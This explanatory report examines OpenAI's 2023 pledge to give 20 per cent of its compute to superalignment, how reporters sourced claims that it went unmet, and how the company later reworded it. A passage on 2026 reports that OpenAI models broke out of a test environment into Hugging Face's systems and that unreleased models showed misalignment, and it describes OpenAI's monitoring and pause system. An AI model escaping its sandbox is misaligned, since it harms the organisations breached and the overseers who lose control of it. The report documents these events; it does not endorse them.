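|---|---|
| OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute, and its leadership repeatedly turned down requests for GPUs | About six sources |
| The team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Every source he spoke to |
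| Managers routinely refused extra GPUs between budgets; Bob McGrew passed on the refusals and Mira Murati was among those deciding | "The sources", no number |
| Access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023 | Five sources |
| The trouble was there from the start | One source, disputing the others' account |
| Sutskever played no part in the team after the crisis, which cost it its only effective advocate | "Sources", no number |
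| OpenAI never set clear metrics for the 20 per cent | One source |
| The shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas | One source |

Every source confirmed the article's most important claim, that the team never came close to getting 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Elsewhere in the article Kahn was less precise, referring to OpenAI's "computing power" without giving a date. The July 2023 total was smaller than later ones because the company kept growing, so the team can't have come close to a fifth of those either.

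The sources could judge whether the pledge was kept without knowing OpenAI's exact total compute. If the promised fifth was roughly 20,000 H100s, it came to about 800 chips for each of the team's 25 or so members, and researchers would have noticed whether they had anything like that.

### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and this budget set the Superalignment team's regular allocation. A team that wanted to start a new project between budget meetings could request extra GPU capacity, called "flex" compute. The sources said the Superalignment team's regular allocation was far below the promised share and that higher-ups routinely rejected its flex requests.

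The sources described a team that had a small fraction of the promised compute, asked for more, and didn't get it. Either the small regular budget or the refusals alone would be fairly easy to defend. If the team had been getting its full 20 per cent in the regular budget, OpenAI could have refused it extra GPUs without breaking any promise. A small regular budget might only have meant that the researchers had no use for more yet, and Leike had said in 2023 that nothing in the field was ready to run at scale. But the team kept asking for GPUs, so it presumably had something to run on them.

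McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that its requests had been refused. The sources said Murati, the chief technology officer, and others at OpenAI took part in the decisions. Team members would have heard the refusals directly from McGrew, so they are good witnesses to those. They are less likely to have been present when the executives decided, so what they said about Murati may be second-hand. Kahn did not name Altman among the people deciding.

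Leike co-wrote the pledge but evidently had no authority to fulfil it. Like any other team, his had to apply for the compute to executives who had not signed the announcement. Kahn's article does not establish whether those executives ever considered the 20 per cent binding when they drew up a budget.

The report also gives no reasons for the refusals. The most innocent one would be that OpenAI had no GPUs to spare. Nvidia's chips were scarce throughout this period, and flex compute presumably depended on some capacity being free. Kahn had no figures on how often other teams' flex requests succeeded, so it's hard to tell whether managers were refusing this team in particular or nearly everyone. If they were refusing everyone, the refusals look less hostile but not much more consistent with the pledge, since a guaranteed share is only useful when compute is scarce.

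### The board crisis

Most of Kahn's sources connected the shortage with the fight over Altman. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and Sutskever told him the news. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that three days later Sutskever had changed his mind and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. According to Fortune (2023), investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return and a different board. They got both, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

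Kahn reported that Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return. He did not formally leave until May, when the company replaced him as chief scientist with its research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz (2024). Some earlier reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. If they are right, Leike ran the team without him for almost six months.

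The sources thought this mattered because Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He would have had more of it than Leike because he was a co-founder, the chief scientist and, until the crisis, a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI reopens the compute budget every quarter, so each team regularly risks losing out to another. After Sutskever told the chief executive in November that the board had fired him, the Superalignment team had nobody of that rank to speak for it.

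Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* suggested a broader cause. After Sam Altman's firing, many people disparaged AI safety work because they wrongly believed it was why the board had fired him. The board's stated complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On this account, the team would have lost standing even if someone other than Sutskever had led it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had given up his equity, later described a similar change under his own name. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the crisis had removed three directors who focused on AGI safety, and that this "sort of sealed the deal". He estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still at the company by August 2024, and said those who remained were "increasingly marginalized". But he was not on the Superalignment team, and he admitted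 that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He also didn't mention compute, so the interview supports the sources' account of the company after November but not their claims about GPUs.

### When the shortage began

Five sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after the crisis. The sixth disputed this and said the problems had plagued the team "from the get-go", before Sutskever turned on Altman.

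The two accounts that Kahn presented as conflicting overlap a good deal. All his sources agreed that the team had never been close to 20 per cent, so the shortfall already existed in the four and a half months before the crisis. If OpenAI's budgets follow calendar quarters, it would have set two of the team's budgets before the crisis and two after it, and all four fell well short. Sutskever was on the board for the first two, but whatever political capital he had did not get the team its promised share.

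The shortfall may not have been hurting the research yet in 2023. In its first months the team had about 20 people and was still hiring, so it may have had little use for a fifth of OpenAI's compute. By early 2024 it had finished its first paper and probably wanted to run larger experiments. The same small budget would then have limited it much more, even if nobody had cut it. This is only a guess, and five people who knew the team blamed the aftermath of the crisis instead. But Kahn had no quarter-by-quarter figures, so he couldn't show whether the team's allocation fell or its needs grew.

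If the trouble started only after November, OpenAI may have meant its July promise and dropped it after a fight about something else, but if the trouble was there from the beginning, the company never started to honour the commitment. Kahn wrote that the revelations called into question "how serious OpenAI ever was" about the pledge, and the word "ever" fits the lone dissenter's account better than that of the other five.

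Evidence from 2026 suggests that Sutskever and Altman were at odds well before the crisis. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. So Sutskever, the team's main advocate, had already been considering Altman's removal for some eight months when he and Leike announced the pledge. It is unclear whether Altman knew this or whether it affected the team's first budgets.

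### What the shortage cost the research

Only one source described what the team couldn't do. This person, apparently the one who had described the missing metrics, said the lack of compute had stymied the team's "more ambitious ideas". Kahn did not identify those ideas or say how many GPUs they would have needed.

Leike and TechCrunch's source had already complained about compute in general terms. TechCrunch also reported, in a passage OODA Loop reprinted, that the problem was one reason several team members, including Leike, resigned. TechCrunch's source may have been one of the six people Kahn cited, so the TechCrunch account may not be independent confirmation.

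Kahn noted that the team had published research, but he overstated its results, describing the December 2023 paper as "successfully getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one". The weak model in those experiments only supplied training answers and did not control anything. Someone relying on Kahn's description could conclude that the team had solved an important part of the problem on a small budget.

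The refused requests may have been for early work on the automated alignment researcher or for side projects. Without knowing which experiments the team gave up, nobody can say how much the refusals set back alignment research. Withholding compute from a project that wouldn't have worked would still break the pledge, but it would do little harm to the field.

### Anonymous sources and a silent company

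Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. The fear of losing jobs implies that at least some of them still worked at OpenAI, which had just reassigned the team's remaining members. Their concern about equity came from the exit agreements that Vox had exposed four days earlier.

OpenAI had not yet released former staff from those agreements when Kahn's article came out. On 24 May the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had emailed former employees saying it would not cancel their vested units and would release them from non-disparagement terms, unless the terms bound both sides. It was still unclear whether former staff could join the company's share sales. Kahn's sources therefore still had good reason to be afraid when they spoke to him, and anyone still at OpenAI could lose their job regardless of what the exit paperwork said.

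Because the six sources are anonymous, it is hard for readers to judge how close they were to the facts. Someone "familiar with the functioning of" a team could be a member, a former member or a colleague in another group. If all six were members, they made up about a quarter of the team. They probably talked to one another, and people who share a grievance can come to share a version of events, so their matching accounts are weaker evidence than six independent ones. But they disagreed about when the trouble started, which would be less likely if they had agreed on a story beforehand.

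OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and the company did not immediately respond when Quartz followed up the story. Although OpenAI had explained the team's break-up to Bloomberg, Axios and Gizmodo only days before, its silence was not necessarily an admission. It had also not answered a request from Fortune's Hetzner on 15 May, when the subject was only the two resignations, and Kahn did not mention how long he had given the company to reply.

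The closest thing to a company response in the article is a joint post that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written in answer to Leike. They thanked him and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work about future ones. A company might give that as a reason for moving compute away from a team like Superalignment, but the passages Kahn quoted do not mention compute. The article therefore has no account of the decisions from anyone who made them, and no explanation of what OpenAI thought counted towards the 20 per cent.

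### How strong the article is

Kahn deserves credit for including the dissent about timing and the source who said the target had been vague from the start, with schedules ranging from 20 per cent a year to almost nothing until the fourth year. Both complicated his story, and the second gives OpenAI its best available defence.

Kahn published no documents, usage figures or independent measure of the team's compute that readers could check. A single quarterly budget showing the team's compute and the company's total would have settled most of the question. He also did not estimate the share the team received. The "1% or 2%" in the article is part of one source's example of a possible schedule, though readers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

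Kahn also counted only the compute that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team. Leike had said in 2023 that the compute was for work on superalignment and that other teams might use a lot of it. Kahn did not report whether any of them had. His article is therefore strong evidence that the team got far less than a fifth of the compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as it was worded. Two days later, Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman dropped this distinction in a piece about the company's troubles, which listed the failure to provide the promised compute as fact, without attributing it to sources.

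Kahn could have avoided misdating Leike's resignation, because Fortune had already published the right date in Hetzner's article. Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) also put the resignation on Tuesday night. The mistake seems to have started on Friday 17 May, when Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, treated Leike's long thread as news of his resignation and dated the resignation "just a couple of days after" Sutskever's. Kahn apparently changed this to "two days" the following week.

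The date is one of the few statements in the article that outsiders can check against a public record, so the slip is a reason to be a little careful with those nobody can check.

### Whether it casts doubt on OpenAI's other promises

Kahn wrote that his findings called into question whether people should trust "other public commitments the company makes". The only other case he discussed at any length was the actress Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices. Johansson said that Altman had twice asked to use her voice and that Sky sounded strikingly like her. OpenAI said it had paid a different actress, whom it could not legally name. That dispute was about whether OpenAI was telling the truth about something it had done. It might make someone trust the company less in general, but it gives little information about whether the company keeps its promises.

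The same is true of what former executives have since told the court about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati, who Kahn's sources said was among those refusing the team's requests, said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These serious accusations were made in a lawsuit over control of the company and concern how Altman treated his colleagues.

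Later commitments make a better test, and two from 2026 had different outcomes. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match its rival Anthropic in letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The assessors would get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that this fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the programme was meant to meet a separate agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

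As with the compute pledge, OpenAI made a generous promise in public and then appeared to deliver something smaller. This time outsiders can see the gap, because Apollo plans to publish two reports that list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. The Superalignment team had no comparable way to report how much compute it was getting.

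The other commitment was legally binding. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required the nonprofit controlling the company to appoint, within a year, one more director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that is very critical of the company, accepted that this met the requirement. It called the appointment the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were then independent of the for-profit's board.

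This makes Kahn's inference look too broad. The requirement OpenAI met had a number and a deadline and was backed by an attorney general. The compute pledge had a number, but OpenAI did not publish the total it applied to or a timetable, and no outsider had a right to check. It was also far more expensive to keep than a promise to appoint a director. People have good reason to doubt promises like the compute pledge from OpenAI, and probably from its competitors, which are short of the same chips.

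Two later cases are a small sample, and critics of the company judged both. Critics have little reason to write about promises a company keeps. A fair test of Kahn's suggestion would require listing everything OpenAI had publicly committed to by May 2024, including the dull items, and checking whether it kept each one.

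## OpenAI's answers to reporters and to the Senate

OpenAI did not reply to Kahn, and apparently nobody at the company spoke publicly about the 20 per cent for another ten weeks. Its executives then addressed it in answering five US senators, and described the pledge in terms that Sutskever and Leike had not used in July 2023.

### The post of 18 May 2024

Altman first responded to Leike's criticism in a few lines on X, agreeing that there was a lot more to do and promising a longer post within days. On Saturday 18 May, Brockman published that post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, and signed it for both of them. They wrote that they wanted to explain OpenAI's overall strategy in light of the questions Leike's departure had raised.

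They said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and had called early for international governance. They also said it had been laying the foundations for releasing models safely, and gave the example of GPT-4 and the monitoring for abuse after its release. Their third point was that safety work had to keep up with each new model because the future would be harder than the past. They said the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, helped make this systematic. They expected AI systems to start taking actions on users' behalf, and accepted that meeting the safety bar for such systems might delay releases.

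Altman and Brockman did not mention compute, the 20 per cent pledge or the Superalignment team, although Leike had complained of a compute shortage the day before.

Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated the post as a reassurance that the departures had forced OpenAI to give. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted it much as Kahn did, as a preference for testing current models over theoretical work on future ones. The post only partly supports this reading. Altman and Brockman listed "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, among the hard problems to be solved, and this technique was central to the Superalignment team's plan. They also promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They may well have meant to keep funding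 long-range alignment work, but they did not say how much funding it would get.

### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman after employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led the group, and Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King also signed. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) reported that The Washington Post, which had published the employees' warnings, obtained the letter first.

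The US Senate (2024) letter has twelve questions for OpenAI to answer by 13 August, and the first is about the pledge. The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage it was devoting. In a footnote they cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article.

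Kahn's reporting from anonymous sources had therefore led senators to ask OpenAI about the pledge in a letter. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's request for comment, but it answered the senators almost two weeks before their deadline.

The senators' loosely worded question helped OpenAI. They left out the pledge's limit to compute "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, so Altman's staff could accept the wider purpose without arguing for it. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes and give no number. OpenAI would have found it harder to avoid a question about how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that alignment researchers had used since.

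### Kwon's reply and Altman's post

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote the reply, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* dates to Wednesday 31 July. In three sentences on the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI had promised the previous July to spend a minimum of 20 per cent of the compute "we had secured" on AI safety, spread over a "multi-year period". He said OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover the safety work of all its teams and not only one of them, and that it was continuing to uphold it.

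Altman summarised this on X in a post dated 1 August, which NDTV embedded in its copy of Bloomberg's story. He wrote that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it would give at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. The pledge had now appeared in four versions:

| Who | Share | Of which compute | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike, July 2023 | 20 per cent | What OpenAI had secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
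| The senators, 22 July 2024 | 20 per cent | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon, 31 July 2024 | At least 20 per cent | What OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman, 1 August 2024 | At least 20 per cent | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon still limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured. Altman dropped that limit, and most readers would take "the computing resources" to mean all of them. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, that reading would have raised the promised fifth from about 20,000 H100s to about 80,000 by the end of 2024. Altman also presented his version as a repeat of the 2023 announcement, although Sutskever and Leike had not written "at least" or promised anything to safety efforts across the company.

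Kwon did not dispute Kahn's report. If the compute was for the whole company, OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team very little of it without breaking its word, so he did not need to discuss what the team got. He gave no figure, and he did not describe the steps the senators had asked for. His statement that OpenAI was upholding the commitment is hard to test because a "multi-year period" has no end date. He could have been right even if OpenAI had so far used almost none of the compute, provided it planned to use most of it in the last year.

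Elsewhere in the letter he repeated the company's assurances about non-disparagement agreements and vested equity, which made it safer for most former members of the team to dispute his account in public. But he did not directly answer the senators' request that OpenAI remove any terms that could stop employees who spoke out from selling their shares. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies who wrote about the letter a few days later, thought this left former staff a little more afraid than necessary, though he presumed that OpenAI would never shut them out of a sale.

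### Whether the pledge always covered the whole company

OpenAI has a good case that the compute was never the Superalignment team's own budget. The longer wording of the pledge and Leike's remarks to Wiblin both support this, and Sutskever and Leike implied that the company had other research bets when they called the team its "chief" one. At least one newspaper, the South China Morning Post, understood it this way from the start, reporting in July 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating the compute to the problem and that "in addition" it was forming a new team.

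Kwon could also have argued that superintelligence alignment has no firm boundary, since the same methods may work on both current and future models. OpenAI had warned in the announcement that its research priorities would "evolve substantially" and that it would probably add entirely new research areas. With the Superalignment team gone, the company might reasonably have decided that its work on aligning current models was the best way to align later ones.

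This would be a good reason to change the pledge in 2024, but Kwon wrote that the wider meaning had "always" been the intention, and the 2023 text is evidence against that. Sutskever and Leike named superintelligence alignment as the purpose, and they treated the safety of current models and risks such as misuse as separate, existing work. Strictly, they were describing the team's remit there and not the compute, but this still puts those risks in a different category from the problem the compute was for. OpenAI can't have meant the same 20 per cent to cover them unless it used "superintelligence alignment" in 2023 to mean nearly everything its safety staff did.

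OpenAI also passed up chances to say that the pledge covered safety work across the company. In May 2024 Altman and Brockman listed such work in a post responding to Jan Leike, who had just complained about compute, but they did not claim that any of it counted towards the 20 per cent. OpenAI explained the break-up of the team to several outlets that week, and Kahn then asked it directly about the pledge. If everyone in charge had always understood the commitment as company-wide, saying so in one sentence would have made his article much weaker.

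Stein-Perlman at first read the letter as a denial that OpenAI had ever committed compute to Superalignment, and called it "straightforward gaslighting". He admitted that he had not found an explicit statement from the company that the compute was for the team, but he had never heard anyone suggest otherwise, and as far as he knew, people at OpenAI had also understood it that way. He then wrote in a clarification that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, not for the team. He still would not count the work of the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product, or the short-term work of the groups responsible for safeguards and the Preparedness Framework.

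The clarified version fits the 2023 text better than either his first reaction or Kwon's letter, and it makes the charge against OpenAI more modest. Stein-Perlman accepted that, read literally, the commitment might not require OpenAI to give any compute to safety until 2027. He complained that the company had broken its spirit by refusing the team compute, not telling it when any would come, and leaving the public confused about the 20 per cent. He thought Kwon's sentence was close to the most misleading way of expressing such a limited promise. That seems harsh, because Kwon included the words "we had secured", and a careful reader can work out the limit from them. The criticism fits Altman's post better, because Altman left out that phrase, although Stein-Perlman wrote that he had "tweeted the same thing".

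Kwon was therefore right that the pledge was not only for one team, but the announcement did not support extending it to all safety work. The extension matters a lot, because in 2023 OpenAI probably had several times as many people aligning its current products as Leike had on his team. If all of that work counts, together with abuse monitoring and pre-release tests, OpenAI might be able to reach 20 per cent with computing it would have done anyway, which would give alignment researchers nothing extra. Nobody outside the company knows whether that work used enough computing for that.

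### How the press reported the reply

Most reporters treated the reply as a renewed promise. BNN Bloomberg, whose story several other outlets relied on, wrote that OpenAI would "continue to uphold its promise" to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. This closely follows Kwon's wording but omits the word "secured". VentureBeat wrote that the company "remains committed" to giving safety research at least 20 per cent of its compute. Neither outlet mentioned Fortune's article, in which six sources said the company never fulfilled the pledge, although the senators had cited it in the question Kwon was answering.

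The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* did mention the dispute, reporting that Altman had "reaffirmed" the pledge after Leike claimed the company had not kept it. But in his posts in May, Leike had complained only of a shortage of compute. The article attributed to him an accusation that only anonymous sources had made.

Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was living up to its promises and would allocate "up to 20%" of its computing resources to safety. Altman had written "at least", so the article mistakenly turned a minimum into a maximum, which OpenAI could meet by spending only 1 per cent. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) was more guarded and wrote only that OpenAI's safety initiative "includes claims" about the 20 per cent.

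One reason for the light treatment was that Altman had announced bigger news in the same post. OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluates AI models, early access to its next major model. PetaPixel, The Decoder and Engadget all made this their headline, and Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* embedded the post. The sentence on compute looked like background, and few readers would have known that it differed from the 2023 version.

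Before August 2024, the public record contained OpenAI's limited 2023 pledge and a report that the company had not honoured it. Later coverage added several articles in which OpenAI seemed to be promising a fifth of all its compute.

### The missing accounting

OpenAI appears to have published no accounting of the pledge by December 2026. It had not said how much compute it meant in July 2023, how much it had since used for superintelligence alignment or for safety as a whole, or which work it counted. A figure may appear in a document about something else, but the company passed up several good opportunities to give one in 2026.

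*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, explained why the company had slowed some of its training. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests had then suggested that Astra, a model not yet released, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules class as critical. The company wrote that it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research" and that it was moving safety and alignment workloads into its new, more secure computing environments before others. The second statement at least describes giving safety work priority in the use of machines, which the Superalignment team apparently lacked in 2024. But OpenAI did not say what share of its compute went to alignment research.

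Altman was slightly more forthcoming in an interview with Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In a passage that thezvi reproduced, he said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no amount there. Three months later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes how the company handles risk from training to release. It is organised around four layers of protection and explains how the safeguards fit together, but not what resources they get.

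The August shift came just after the start of the pledge's fourth year, which runs from July 2026 to July 2027. Most of the compute would be due in that year under the back-loaded schedule that one of Kahn's sources had described. OpenAI could therefore present the shift as finally keeping the pledge, but Altman did not. He explained the slowdown by saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", so the company seems to have moved the compute because of an urgent problem.

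By this time OpenAI could have met the original promise with a small share of its compute. The most demanding reading with a fixed base is about 20,000 H100s for four years, or 80,000 chip-years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could have done that much work in about 17 days if it had used every machine. The estimates are rough, but even if they were wrong by half, the company could probably have met the total without much trouble and published a flattering account of it. Perhaps it never kept records in this form, which would fit what the source told Kahn about there never being clear metrics, or it may have had no wish to reopen the subject. Compute that arrived in 2026 would also have been too late for the researchers who were asking for it in 2024.

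### The monitoring overhead of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published a 20 per cent figure for safety that is easy to confuse with the pledge. It is the estimated cost of monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour while they work.

In the system's first stage, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages members of the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

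OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools in any other setting. The company put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it because the model has to make many attempts to learn from.

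The 20 per cent overhead is a fraction of the work that OpenAI monitors, whereas the pledge was a fraction of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. If a company has 100 units of compute and monitors 10 units of inference, the monitoring takes 2 more units, or 2 per cent of the total. Even if the company used all its compute for monitored inference and the monitoring itself, the monitoring would take only about 16.7 units, alongside 83.3 units of inference. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing the system covers, so outsiders can't convert the figure into a share of the total.

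The press mostly reported this accurately. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the system adds about 20 per cent to the cost of what it covers, and that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described an additional 20 per cent compute burden on aspects of training. Constantin's headline omits that the figure applies only to what the system covers, so someone who read only the headline could think OpenAI was now spending a fifth of its compute on safety.

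The purpose also differs, though less completely. The monitoring protects OpenAI and others from existing models, and in 2023 Leike put monitoring for abuse outside his team's work. But the Superalignment team had also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and problems inside a model, and the new detectors do something similar. The research behind them might fairly count as superintelligence alignment, and perhaps some of the compute used to run them might too, since the 2023 announcement referred to scaling methods up to deployment.

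Under Altman's 2024 wording, all of it would count, because monitoring is plainly a safety effort. The compute that OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, would also count. Sutskever and Leike would have had no reason to count investigating a security breach as research on superintelligence.

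## How reporters corroborated an allocation that never happened

When a company gives a team more GPUs, the team's share of the quarterly budget goes up, the scheduling software logs its jobs, and the people who ran those jobs remember them. A reporter could establish the transfer from any one of these. It is much harder to establish that a company never made a transfer, because nobody writes a document to record that. The reporter needs the whole budget, the requests that managers turned down, or accounts from the people who would have received the GPUs.

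OpenAI holds the budgets and logs, and presumably most of the written refusals of compute requests, so reporters had to rely on people's accounts. Members of the Superalignment team knew how much compute they had received, but not necessarily how much other groups were using on the same problem.

In May 2024 TechCrunch's source said OpenAI had refused some of the team's requests for compute, and Kahn's sources said the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent. Neither report gave the team's actual percentage, and no figure was published until almost two years later.

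### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people can trust Altman. It included a few paragraphs on the pledge, which thezvi quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that the team actually had between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute.

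This is a much stronger claim than any in Kahn's article. A team with 10 per cent would also have been well short of 20, but it could have done a great deal of research. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. On that estimate, 1 to 2 per cent would have been 1,000 to 2,000 chips, or 40 to 80 for each of about 25 people, compared with about 800 each under the promised 20 per cent. Many university researchers would probably have been glad of 40 chips, but OpenAI had not presented the pledge as an effort on that scale.

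The quoted passage gives no period for the figure, so the four people may have been describing the team's whole existence or only its last months. They gave the share as a proportion of the company's compute, presumably its total at the time rather than the July 2023 base, though the difference is small for such a short-lived team.

Farrow and Marantz also estimated that the promised compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI published neither the total from which the 20 per cent would be drawn nor a schedule for providing it, so that figure can only be a rough guess.

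### The oldest cluster

A researcher on the Superalignment team told the New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". A cluster is a group of connected GPUs that can work on the same job. Newer clusters have faster chips and usually more memory, which matters a lot for experiments on the largest models.

If the four people were counting GPUs, the age of the chips would make the team's share of computing power smaller than 1 to 2 per cent. Suppose a company has 100 GPUs and gives a team two old ones, while the other 98 each do three times as much work. The team has 2 per cent of the GPUs but only about 0.7 per cent of the computing power. If the four were already measuring computing power, the 1 to 2 per cent figure needs no adjustment.

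The old hardware has a fairly innocent explanation. The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the machines it was running that summer became its older ones as it installed newer chips. A team using those machines would have ended up on ageing hardware even if OpenAI had kept its word. This explanation is only partial, because Leike included purchase orders in the total from which the 20 per cent was calculated, and some of those orders were presumably for newer chips.

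The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. The researchers could see which cluster they were using but had to infer why. OpenAI could be right if, for example, the best chips went to training its next model, but the team would have been just as short of them.

Short summaries of the investigation tend to merge the claims about the percentage and the hardware. According to Tech Brew, the team "only got around 1%–2% (on the oldest hardware)". This wording extends one researcher's claim about "most" of the team's compute to all of it, and wrongly suggests that everyone who gave the percentage also vouched for the hardware.

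### What Leike and Murati reportedly said

Leike told the New Yorker on the record, "It was a pretty effective retention tool," apparently referring to the pledge, though "it" could also mean the team. In July 2023 he had told Wiblin that the commitment showed OpenAI was serious because "nobody forced them to" make it. His later remark suggests that OpenAI may have volunteered the promise to keep employees who were worried about superintelligence.

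Farrow described something similar from OpenAI's early years in *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, where he and Marantz discussed their reporting with Remnick. He said OpenAI couldn't always match Google's salaries but could tell recruits they would be working for "the good guys".

None of this shows that OpenAI made the pledge in bad faith. Making a promise helps a company retain staff even when it fully intends to keep it. thezvi's heading for the passage, "Superalignment Was Always Fake", goes beyond what Leike said, because Leike was describing the pledge's effect, not Altman's intentions. The article's account of the team's origins is also consistent with good or bad faith. Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in meetings in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning it and argued for an in-house team instead.

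The strongest evidence about intent is a conversation between Leike and Murati, who Kahn's sources said was involved in refusing the team's requests. According to the article, when Leike complained to her about the team's compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, she did not believe that OpenAI could ever have kept its promise.

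The quoted passage doesn't date the conversation or identify who described it, and it paraphrases Murati instead of quoting her. Leike is the obvious candidate for the source, since he was there and was talking to the reporters, but he may have told colleagues at the time, or someone may have kept a message. Murati's exact words matter because "We can't do this now" and "we could never have done this" are quite different admissions, and an angry colleague could easily remember the first as the second.

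In 2023, Leike had defended the 20 per cent figure as one that OpenAI could deliver. He was also relaxed about having to ask for more, and told Wiblin that if solving the problem only took going around asking for GPUs, "I think we've mostly won". Either OpenAI's technical leadership had not agreed to the figure before Sutskever and Leike announced it, or some of its members changed their minds within months.

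### How the three reports compare

| | TechCrunch, May 2024 | Fortune, 21 May 2024 | The New Yorker, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | One person from the team | About six people familiar with the team's work | Four people who worked on or closely with the team, for the share; one researcher, for the hardware; Leike |
| Named | No | No | Leike only, and not for the share |
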